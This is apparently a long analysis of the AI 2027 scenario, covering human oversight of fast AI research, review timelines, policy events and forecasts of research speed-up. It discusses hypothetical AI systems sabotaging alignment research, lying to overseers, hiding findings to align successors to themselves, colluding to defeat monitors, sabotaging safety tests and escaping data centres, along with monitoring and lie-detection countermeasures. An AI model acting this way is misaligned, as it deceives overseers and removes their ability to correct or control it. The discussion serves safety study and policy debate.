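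Directors also know roughly what executives want, and the law gives executives reasons to be honest. A chief executive who wants to deceive the board usually needs subordinates to help or keep quiet, and any of them might report it, but Agent-4's subordinates are copies of Agent-4. A board's usual timetable would also be far too slow for overseeing research at this pace.

Like a board, the staff can still refuse permission, and they can also shut Agent-4 down. But they have to decide when to do either without being able to tell whether a proposal is good.

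### Is checking easier than producing?

One reply is Leike's argument that checking work is easier than doing it, which would mean that people don't need to match Agent-4 to judge its work. Leike made the argument in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* and repeated it in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Many mathematical puzzles are very hard to solve even though a computer can quickly confirm a solution.

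Leike's closest example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, and on accepting the highest-rated papers 94 per cent of the time. Much of the 77 per cent agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent. Committees can also agree and both be wrong, especially if the author has learned what reviewers like.

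The essay also gives exceptions. People can write their own signature more easily than they can tell whether a given squiggle is theirs. Work meant to deceive the reviewer may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. If code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

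How far the reply applies to Agent-4 therefore depends on what people are checking.

| What Agent-4 claims | How people can check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof is correct | A proof-checking program goes through every step | Whether the theorem answers the right question |
| A program works | They run their own tests on an isolated computer | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
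| A training method saves computing power | A separate team repeats the measurement | Harm to abilities that nobody measured |
| A research agenda is the best available | They look at early results | What other agendas would have found |
| The next model will be safe when it has real power | They test it while it has little power | How it will behave when that changes |

The reply works well for proofs, tested code and repeated measurements. A person who could not have invented a training method can still measure how much computing power it saves.

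It can also work for some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents found ways to reduce ten known faults in models. But the study covered only faults that public benchmarks or automated audits could measure, and it checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following. Its results are weaker evidence about faults that people don't know how to measure.

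The reply doesn't work for the choice of research agenda, because people can't judge whether Agent-4 chose well without knowing what the company would have discovered if it had used its chips differently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes judging whether a proposed direction is sound, which researchers can now test, from deciding which questions to consider, which they can't. A reviewer might correctly approve every proposal on Agent-4's list without realising that the most important one was missing.

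Safety claims about untested conditions are even harder to judge, because OpenBrain can't safely give a model real power to see what it does. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts alignment with making AI more capable, where a company can eventually measure its progress by its revenue and can recover from a failure and try again. For alignment, the reader argues, the company has only human judgement, which may be wrong.

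Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research relies on experiments and people have a good record of judging experimental science. People would also only need to check the work of AI researchers about as good as the best human experts, because those AIs could then help improve the methods for checking everything else. But OpenBrain hardly has a stage when its AIs are at that level, since Agent-3 is weak at alignment research and Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any person. Carlsmith doubts that untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory even if AI systems debated it for them, and suggests that human string theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman work.

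### If Agent-4 meant well

A well-meaning Agent-4 would not sabotage alignment research, and it would explain its work as clearly as it could. Staff would probably be right to follow its advice most of the time. They would still need evidence that it meant well, and they couldn't get this evidence by judging its research.

They would also have to worry about honest mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without deliberate sabotage, automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. Human scientists have made large mistakes without anyone deceiving them. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. They could correct their mistake because they could keep testing their theories,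 but a company that wrongly decides a model is safe may start using it before anyone finds the mistake.

AI agents doing research may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the purpose of the test to the model it is testing. A reviewer could easily fix this but might never think to look for it.

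The copies' shared blind spots would also matter when people combined many studies. Ten studies that each suggest a model is safe could all rest on the same false assumption. If Agent-4 treated the studies as independent evidence, it might honestly report a risk much lower than the true one.

Bowkis and colleagues compare people at this stage to a funding body that assesses the results of a research grant. They suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. A separate AI would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved. A well-meaning Agent-4 could do much of this work. People would have less to read but would still have to judge whether studies of existing models were good evidence about the next model.

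## October 2027 in the scenario: decisions on a human calendar

In October 2027 a committee votes on whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, weeks after Agent-3 found signs that Agent-4 was sabotaging alignment research. That is quick for a company or government, but OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and Agent-4 has kept working in the meantime.

### From memo to vote

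After the alignment researchers circulate their memo in September, OpenBrain's leaders hold a series of tense meetings. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even a less capable one. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. They don't order a stop, so Agent-4 keeps working.

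In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House was already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands an existing contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The committee exists largely because somebody leaked the memo, and in May OpenBrain had pushed out some of the staff most likely to leak.

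The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that gives Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

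*AI 2027* splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess, with only two members voting differently. The story had to be able to go either way at this point, so the close vote is weak evidence of how a real committee would divide.

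### How much happens during a review

The progress multiplier gives a simple estimate of how much research a company does while people deliberate:

years of progress = multiplier × days of deliberation ÷ 365

The result is in years of progress at the unaided pace.

| Length of review | Multiplier of 1.5 (early 2026) | 10 (June 2027) | 50 (September 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.03 years | 0.2 years | 1 year |
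| 30 days | 0.12 years | 0.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 90 days | 0.4 years | 2.5 years | 12.3 years |

A committee in September 2027 would have to finish its review in under 22 hours for AI to progress no more in that time than it did during a 30-day review in early 2026.

The formula assumes a constant multiplier during the review. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4's multiplier eventually reaches 70. If it rose steadily from 50 to 70 over the 30 days, the company would make 4.9 years of algorithmic progress instead of 4.1. However, the formula covers only algorithms. With a multiplier of 50, AI progress as a whole would advance by about 2.1 years.

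Diminishing returns could also end this rapid progress early. *AI 2027* gives an example in which only five to ten years' worth of improvements are left. With a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would use them up in 37 to 73 days. It could still make 4.1 years of progress during a 30-day review, but it couldn't make 12.3 years' worth during a 90-day review because too few improvements would be left. *AI 2027* predicts that OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design for this reason, although Agent-5 may use a completely new one. This limit wouldn't help a slow committee much, since the company would have made all the available improvements before the members voted.

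### What a pause costs

If OpenBrain stopped all research while DeepCent carried on, its two-month lead would shrink by a day for each day of the pause. A 30-day review would use up half the lead, and a 60-day review all of it. The lead is also larger than it sounds, because OpenBrain made about six years' worth of ordinary progress in August and September, with multipliers of 25 and 50. Faster research therefore makes a pause more urgent, but it also means OpenBrain would lose more by pausing.

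But the safety team proposes going back to Agent-3, not stopping completely, and OpenBrain's multiplier would then fall to about 25. DeepCent had a multiplier of 10 in August, two months after OpenBrain, so if it stays two months behind it will reach 25 in October. The two companies would then advance at about the same speed until DeepCent had an equivalent of Agent-4. On this rough calculation, OpenBrain would lose much less of its lead in the first month of the safety team's plan than the plan's opponents claim. Its lead would still be smaller than if it continued with Agent-4, since in the race ending the lead grows to three months by November. In the slowdown ending, the lead is gone by December.

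Executives at real companies describe a similar problem. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own, and they want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. A restriction that also bound DeepCent would let the committee take its time without using up OpenBrain's lead, but those at OpenBrain who oppose a slowdown consider a treaty unlikely.

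### What changes while the committee deliberates

OpenBrain trains its models almost continuously, so a committee that spends a month on September's test results is studying a version of Agent-4 that the company has already replaced. Each round of training can introduce new faults, so reassuring results go out of date fastest. Signs of sabotage should stay relevant for longer, because the safety team's experiments suggest that OpenBrain's methods wouldn't remove a hostile model's aims.

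In the race ending, OpenBrain modifies the Spec after the vote and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders easily convince themselves that they have fixed the problem. Anyone who still wants to stop now has only evidence about an earlier version of Agent-4.

The company also becomes more dependent on Agent-4 during the delay. By September Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation, including its cybersecurity, where some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic and others find and repair weaknesses. After another 30 days, OpenBrain would be relying on four more years' worth of methods and code that its staff mostly hadn't read. If it then went back to Agent-3, it would have to abandon that work or maintain it without the only system that understood it. Stopping becomes harder every day as this dependence grows,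 and the researchers give the dependence as a reason to stop.

Agent-4's research can continue without a vote, and it does so while the leaders meet in September and while the White House sets up the committee. If the committee's members asked for another month of tests before deciding, they would in effect approve four more years' worth of that research. The chief executive's compromise has a similar effect, because the research continues while the company adds its safeguards.

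An early decision to continue also makes it easier to continue later. By November in the race ending, the members have concluded that things are probably fine and have seen nothing bad happen since, so they give Agent-5 more autonomy.

### Stopping first and reviewing later

A committee can order a stop without following the research, as long as its members have a reason to worry and a way to switch the system off. In August 2027, government and OpenBrain officials agree to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres where they detect anything suspicious, so they could plausibly halt Agent-4 within hours.

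The speed of research matters most when research continues during the review. Over 30 days, OpenBrain would make 4.1 years' worth of progress with Agent-4 running and about two years' worth with Agent-3. With only its human staff, it would make 30 days' worth, and the committee could deliberate at roughly the pace boards and governments are used to.

Suppose Agent-4 had to stop as soon as the alignment researchers raised a credible warning, and could restart only with the committee's approval. A 5–5 tie would then keep it off, instead of leaving it running as a tie on a motion to stop it would. The 6–4 vote in the race ending would still restart it, but the members would have had time to gather better evidence first. In the slowdown ending, the evidence that persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down emerges only after the committee has restricted it, so a committee that demanded this evidence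 before acting might never have got it.

Under this rule, two false alarms, each followed by a 30-day review, would use up a two-month lead if all research stopped. Staff might hesitate to raise a warning if they knew it would cause such a long delay. During a review, OpenBrain would also have to defend itself without Agent-4 against the state hackers who stole Agent-2. It could stop only the research and leave Agent-4 in charge of security, but then the model under suspicion would still control the network.

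In June 2026, the US government stopped a real model before reviewing it. The AI company Anthropic had released the model on 9 June as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either version and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers.

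The review came afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

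Officials stopped a leading model three days after its release and took another 18 days to decide that it could return. They didn't need to understand the model to do this. But if Anthropic's account is right, they stopped it over a minor problem, and the company warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Eighteen days is short for a government review, yet in September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain would make 2.5 years' worth of progress in that time if it kept using the model internally.

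Within Anthropic, the order covered only foreign employees' use of the models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June that exempted them. As Anthropic described the order, American employees could have kept using the models for research the whole time.

### Review periods in 2026

On 2 June, ten days before the US government stopped Anthropic's models, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of its hacking ability. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted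 partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

TechTarget reported that a draft had allowed 90 days for review. With a multiplier of 50, the cut to 30 days would reduce the progress made during a review from 12.3 years' worth to 4.1, but it would leave officials a third of the time to find a problem. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses, so a developer can't be sure of an answer by any particular date. OpenBrain would make more than eight years' worth of progress during the 60 days allowed for designing the framework.

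The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it would never begin for Agent-4, which OpenBrain keeps in-house. The order allows developers to ask about models still under development but doesn't require them to, and a company can use a model for its own research without telling anyone.

Some critics think the framework is less voluntary than it looks. The Center for American Progress argued that the export controls on Anthropic had in practice turned the framework into a licensing system. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the June action the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, although it was closer to a recall, since the models were already on sale. If the critics are right, companies may feel compelled to submit models before releasing them, but they would feel much less pressure to submit a model they never meant to release.

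The European Union's AI Act has no fixed review period before release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, demand that developers reduce serious risks, restrict or withdraw models from the market, and impose fines. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold for the computing power used in training. With a multiplier of 50, developers would make 1.9 years' worth of progress in those two weeks.

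These powers also centre on models that companies put on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that Agent-4 is essential to OpenBrain's products, but OpenBrain could reply that it uses the model only for research, and Agent-4 would keep working during the dispute.

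*AI 2027* anticipates this gap. OpenBrain promises to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so British officials know nothing about the models it uses only internally. The Oversight Committee can rule on Agent-4 because its authority comes from OpenBrain's contract with the government, which doesn't depend on a release.

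## After October 2027 in the scenario: what the slowdown changes

The committee's 6–4 vote decides what kind of oversight OpenBrain has from then on. In the race ending, the company keeps its existing monitors, and the AIs gradually gain control of those monitors. In the slowdown ending, it builds new models whose reasoning people can read. This works for a few months, but by April 2028 people can't keep up with the AIs in that ending either.

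### The race ending

OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs without changing Agent-4's aims, and Agent-4 becomes more careful not to produce new ones. Weaker models can still read most of its research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies, so the monitoring still has some use. The alignment team writes urgent memos about this, but the company ignores them, as it has ignored many others.

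In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in November, using what it has learned about its own workings. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 and monitors them with Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak for the job, and Agent-4 is secretly working with Agent-5. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system and is trying to sabotage it.

Cost also weakens the monitoring. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so paying more for a less capable model is hard to justify, and Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. OpenBrain could try to use the techniques that produced Agent-5 to make a cheaper and smarter Agent-3, but Agent-3 doesn't understand them well enough to apply them, and OpenBrain couldn't rely on a monitor built by Agent-4 or Agent-5 to check either model.

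People can still read all the code. Agent-5 could show them a fake version, but this would risk discovery, and they can't understand the real one anyway. By mid-2028, older models are still officially monitoring Agent-5, but the monitoring no longer works. Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. A few people object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use). Others reply that the arguments are convincing and that nothing bad has happened. AI 2027 suggests that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

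### Making Agent-4 explain itself

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the memory bank shared by Agent-4's copies before shutting Agent-4 down. Until then the copies could exchange information in a form that neither people nor Agent-3 could read, but now they have to message one another in English on Slack. *AI 2027* puts the number of copies at half a million at this point, although the race ending has only 300,000.

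The lock also makes it harder for the copies of Agent-4 to keep their lies consistent. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and copies that can no longer look up what the others said have to invent new ones to protect the old.

OpenBrain then uses weaker models that are fast enough to read every message. Monitoring everything Agent-4 computed would have taken far more computing power. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that if the company used 1 per cent of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run, it could cover only a tenth of the model's computation. There is much less to check in the messages. The copies of Agent-4 also have to coordinate through them, so a large conspiracy would be difficult to run without leaving some trace there.

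The alignment team uses the lies it finds to train an AI lie detector. Companies already had such detectors but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. Agent-4's real lies should be better training material than staged ones. However, the team can only use lies that a weaker model has spotted, so the detector may still miss the more skilful ones.

The lock makes a joint plan easier to detect, but it doesn't reveal what any one copy is thinking. Each copy presumably still thinks in neuralese, which OpenBrain removes only in its next model. The copies could also hide meanings in ordinary-looking English.

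OpenBrain's ten or so experienced alignment researchers were also too few to judge everything the monitors found. The company quickly vets and brings in several dozen leading outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. The newcomers reduce groupthink because they haven't spent months accepting the company's assumptions. More copies of Agent-3 could not have taken their place, since people couldn't trust its judgement of alignment research.

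The enlarged team investigates Agent-4's work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. It isolates versions of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks them all the same questions about their earlier research. At first they all claim that the techniques are too complicated for people, and give explanations that nobody can follow. Agent-4 gives the same excuse in the race ending, where the company ignores the alignment team's suspicions. In the slowdown ending, the questioners are interpretability experts who ask many detailed follow-up questions. The copies contradict one another because they are isolated and can't agree on a story.

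Asking more questions makes it more likely that two lying copies of a model will contradict each other. As a rough calculation, suppose each question has four believable false answers and each copy picks one at random. Two copies would match on all of ten questions only about once in a million attempts. Real copies of a model think alike, so they would match more often. But even with a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same lie on each question, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten questions without a contradiction, and a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through 50.

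The questioners would also need to allow for honest differences between versions. With a multiplier of 50, a version saved a week earlier lacks about a year's worth of research, so the comparison is fair only for work that both versions have had access to.

The team uses the contradictions and the lie detector to work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and was hiding its discoveries so that it could use them to align the next model to itself. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The investigation succeeds partly because the discoveries, though complicated, are not completely beyond human understanding. If they had been, the experts might still have caught Agent-4 lying, but would have found it much harder to learn what it was lying about.

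### Safer-1 and the price of readable reasoning

With the outside researchers' help, OpenBrain can explore dozens of approaches to alignment at once. It puts the most resources into making models think in English and keeping those thoughts faithful to the models' actual reasoning. The result is Safer-1, which starts from the same basic training as Agent-2 but has no neuralese.

OpenBrain takes several measures meant to keep the model's chain of thought an accurate record of its reasoning. It doesn't train the thoughts to look nice, because this could teach the model to write acceptable thoughts while acting on others. Paraphrasers reword the text, which should destroy any code hidden in the choice of words. For large tasks, one copy of the model makes the plan, another explains the plan, and a third carries it out.

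Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's and rewards deception and the pursuit of power. But people can generally understand what it is thinking, so they would quickly notice any substantial plotting. OpenBrain can therefore use Safer-1 without trusting it, whereas it had to rely on Agent-4 without being able to understand its thinking or trust it.

In the main text of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down before building Safer-1. But in a footnote Agent-4 helps to train the new model, even though it has just tried to corrupt its successor. Research now moves so fast that people have little chance of keeping up without Agent-4's help, and they think they can control it.

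Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The slower pace hurts OpenBrain in its race with DeepCent but gives people more time. At a multiplier of 70, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in 5.2 days, during which ten alignment researchers can do 52 person-days of work. At a multiplier of 20, the same progress takes 18 days, and 50 researchers can do about 910 person-days. Each year's worth of progress therefore gets about 17 times as much expert attention, and the experts can now also read the model's reasoning.

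By November DeepCent is catching up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the US president uses emergency production powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing it and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. OpenBrain still loses its lead by December, but it has far more computing power than DeepCent. Without that advantage, it might have had to either fall behind or return to a faster, less readable model.

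Concentrating so much power creates another oversight problem, because a few executives or officials could use the AIs for their own ends. The expanded Oversight Committee must therefore approve every change to the Spec. All its members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the records of every conversation with the models, excluding consumers' data. These rules help members watch one another but don't make the research easier to understand.

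### From Safer-2 to Safer-4

Over the next month hundreds more alignment researchers join the project. They train many models in different ways and read their thoughts to see which parts of the Spec each has absorbed. This lets them tell whether a change in training has altered a model's aims or only its behaviour, which OpenBrain could not do with Agent-3. By January 2028 they have found a method that produces Safer-2, which is aligned as well as readable.

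AI 2027 lists some techniques that this method might include. OpenBrain could limit what a model knows about its situation during parts of its training, so that the model has less chance to fake good behaviour. The company could also have models debate one another, or spend 40 per cent of its training computation on alignment instead of 1 per cent.

Safer-2 performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October, which implies a multiplier of about 70. In the story, readable reasoning therefore delays OpenBrain by about three months but does not permanently limit its models' ability. This assumption is important because if models that think in text could never become good enough to do this research, the company would have to choose between speed and oversight for as long as its rivals kept going.

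| Model | Date | Progress multiplier | Aligned? | Who can follow its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Autumn 2027 | 20 | No | People |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70 | Yes | People |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Apparently | Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | – | Probably | Safer-3, according to the plan |

OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning as soon as it has a model it trusts. Safer-3 uses a more advanced design similar to Agent-4's, so people can't follow its thinking, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 then oversees Safer-4, and the company plans to continue this way indefinitely.

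OpenBrain had relied on a similar chain before, when Agent-2 monitored Agent-3 and Agent-3 monitored Agent-4. The new chain has a better start, because people have read Safer-2's thoughts and have good reason to trust its reports, but a failure at any step could still break it. If each model had a 95 per cent chance of passing the right goals on to the next, the chance that the goals were still right after ten steps would be about 60 per cent. The chain could be safer if each overseer were better at the job than the one before.

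On the AXRP podcast, Lifland explained how Agent-4 could align Agent-5 to itself, and gave two reasons why AIs might be better than people at aligning their successors. First, they could put in far more work. Agent-4 could probably do at least 1,000 times as much as human researchers, adjusted for quality. Second, it might be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to give a model new ones, though Lifland was unsure about this. If both reasons are right, they also make it more likely that Safer-2's good goals would survive in later models.

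By April 2028, almost half a million copies of Safer-4 (almost a million in an older version of the scenario) are working at 40 times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as nearly 20 million people, and each is vastly more capable than any person. The human alignment researchers can't keep up. The technical staff watch their screens while the AIs tutor them, but the research moves much faster than they can learn.

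Opinions differ on whether Safer-4 is aligned. The safety case seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch a hostile model, but AIs wrote most of both. The alignment team knows that if it has made a mistake, it won't find out until too late. Some of its members beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and the company continues.

As in the race ending, people now have a convincing safety case that they can't fully check, and a good record so far. But here Safer-4 really is aligned, and people have better reasons to think so because they could read the thoughts of the first model in the chain, though those reasons become weaker with each new model.

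DeepCent's experience shows that the later evidence would be worth little without that start. The company chose an alignment method that it hoped would not slow it down. In June 2028 American diplomats warn that its model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer tests designed by Safer-4. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes, although it is completely misaligned. The diplomats suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been in charge of security at the company's data centres.

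OpenBrain could have gone more slowly at this stage. In February, Safer-3 warns that unknown problems could still lead to a loss of control over later models, and that more time would reduce the risk. It offers a deal with China as one option. The president decides to try to win the race instead. The two countries do not agree on a treaty until July, three months after Safer-4 appears.

### How much the ending depends on luck

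In the AXRP interview of August 2026, Lifland said the authors had tried for some time to write a better ending, one that would still turn out well if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They couldn't make it realistic, because a longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions that were very hard to justify. Lifland thought all the authors would agree that the characters in the slowdown ending could not be very confident of success, because the race was still too close and AI was still improving uncomfortably fast.

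In a response to the scenario published on MIRI's site, Max Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one. Harms thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and calls it an exercise in hope, but acknowledges that it wasn't meant to be realistic. Harms expects that a country that went back to weaker models would lose its place to a rival, and that if both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models elsewhere.

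Harms also doubts that OpenBrain would get the chance to question Agent-4. Harms expects that a model that capable would have read *AI 2027*, would know that the committee might shut it down, and would escape from its data centres as a precaution. Lifland thinks escape would usually be a mistake, because the AI would have far fewer chips outside, people might notice and unite against it, and it would lose the chance to gain influence over the company and then the government. But Lifland accepts that escape would make more sense for an AI that couldn't align its successor to itself. OpenBrain takes away Agent-4's chance to do that in the slowdown ending, so Harms's objection is strongest there. The first measures against Agent-4 would work only if its data centres were secure enough to hold it.

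AI 2027 describes the slowdown ending as its authors' best guess at how people might muddle through, with luck and a great deal of alignment work. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they disagree with many of the choices made in this ending and don't recommend it as a plan. They say Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. A footnote suggests that most leading companies expect to follow something closer to the race ending and assume that their AIs won't be misaligned. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project itself recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040.

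## From 2025 to late 2026: disputes and measurements of the speed-up

People lose control so quickly in *AI 2027* because research becomes fifty times faster. Critics disputed that figure from the start, and nobody has measured a speed-up close to it. By December 2025, the scenario's authors expected full automation of coding several years later than they had in April. They moved their forecasts earlier again in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

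### Objections in 2025

In *When Decades Become Days* (2025), the blogger Steve Newman focused on experiments. AI researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which will work, so they change something in the training process, train a model from scratch and check whether it has improved. Each attempt takes engineering work and computing power, and many fail. A company with a fixed supply of chips can't run thousands of times as many experiments, so to make progress thousands of times faster it would have to learn far more from each one.

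Newman calculated how this might affect the speed-up at superintelligence, which the essay puts at 2,500 times (*Takeoff Forecast* gives 2,000). The scenario requires a much smaller speed-up in September 2027. The right-hand column of the table applies Newman's method to a multiplier of 50, using figures that are only illustrative.

| Change in how the company experiments | Newman's example | An example for 50 |
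|---|---|---|
| Better choice of experiments | 10 | 2.5 |
| More learned from each experiment | 5 | 2 |
| No experiments wasted on bugs | 2 | 2 |
| Less computing power per experiment | 25 | 5 |
| Total speed-up | 2,500 | 50 |

Newman thought any one of the gains in the first example would be remarkable. Those in the second are easier to believe. In the authors' survey, the best researcher's taste was worth a factor of 3.25, so a factor of 2.5 is within the human range. The saving in computing power is more doubtful, because companies already have strong reasons to limit how much their experiments use.

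Newman also questioned how the process would get started. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a superhuman coder speeds up research five-fold, but people would have to build that coder without much AI help. Even if AI did 80 per cent of engineers' work instantly, making them five times as productive, research would speed up by less than that because it also needs chips and data. If labour and chips contribute equally, five times the labour makes research about 2.2 times faster (the square root of 5). Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a five-fold speed-up by also counting better use of the chips. Newman accepted that AI could make up the difference if it improved the choice of experiments.

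Newman also objected that OpenBrain has no time to learn from the outside world. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, spent years testing its cars on real roads. When it rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, the idle cars unexpectedly started honking at one another in the middle of the night. Lifland replied that AIs would learn this kind of judgement from large coding projects, where they have to decide how to approach a problem and notice when they are on the wrong track. A commenter on the essay thought that progress in every other ability would need its own experiments. This is a better argument against sudden superintelligence than against fast AI research, since a company can do most AI research on its own computers.

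Other critics examined the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One of its authors agreed with some of their points and promised to change the write-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that a graph they had shared wrongly showed the length of coding tasks AI can manage growing faster than it does in a typical run of their model. These faults affect when the speed-up begins but have little effect on its size.

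### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research further, but the remaining discoveries also get harder. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. If the first doubling of AI capabilities takes five months and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 22 months. If each later doubling instead takes 25 per cent more time, they take nearly 14 years.

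Small differences in the returns to research effort therefore lead to very different forecasts. Tom Davidson, whose survey Kokotajlo and Lifland had used in April 2025, tried with Houlden to estimate these returns, mainly from how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) looks at research taste instead, because its developers expect better taste to drive most of any self-sustaining speed-up. There are years of data on the efficiency trend, but people did most of the research behind it. Taste may be the more relevant measure, but there is much less data on how fast AI acquires it.

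### Why the authors moved coding back by three to five years

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced the separate calculations behind *AI 2027*. It follows a company through three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to do all the work of the company's coding staff. The project calls such an AI an Automated Coder, which is close to the scenario's superhuman coder.

To estimate when this will happen, the model starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The authors guess how long the horizon would have to be for full automation and extend the trend to that point. They then adjust the trend for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI help with research, which would bring it forward. They also expect that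 at some point each doubling of the horizon will become easier than the last, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's taste. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage AI does all the research. More coding labour helps less and less, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. In the fastest simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling quicker than the last, and superintelligence arrives within months. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

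With typical settings, the old model gave 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave 2032. The project says its median moved by roughly three to five years. Better modelling explains more of this change than new evidence does. The old model assumed larger speed-ups from AI that could do only part of the research, which helped bring full automation sooner. For example, six years of ordinary progress would take three years at an average of twice the ordinary speed, but five years at 1.2 times.

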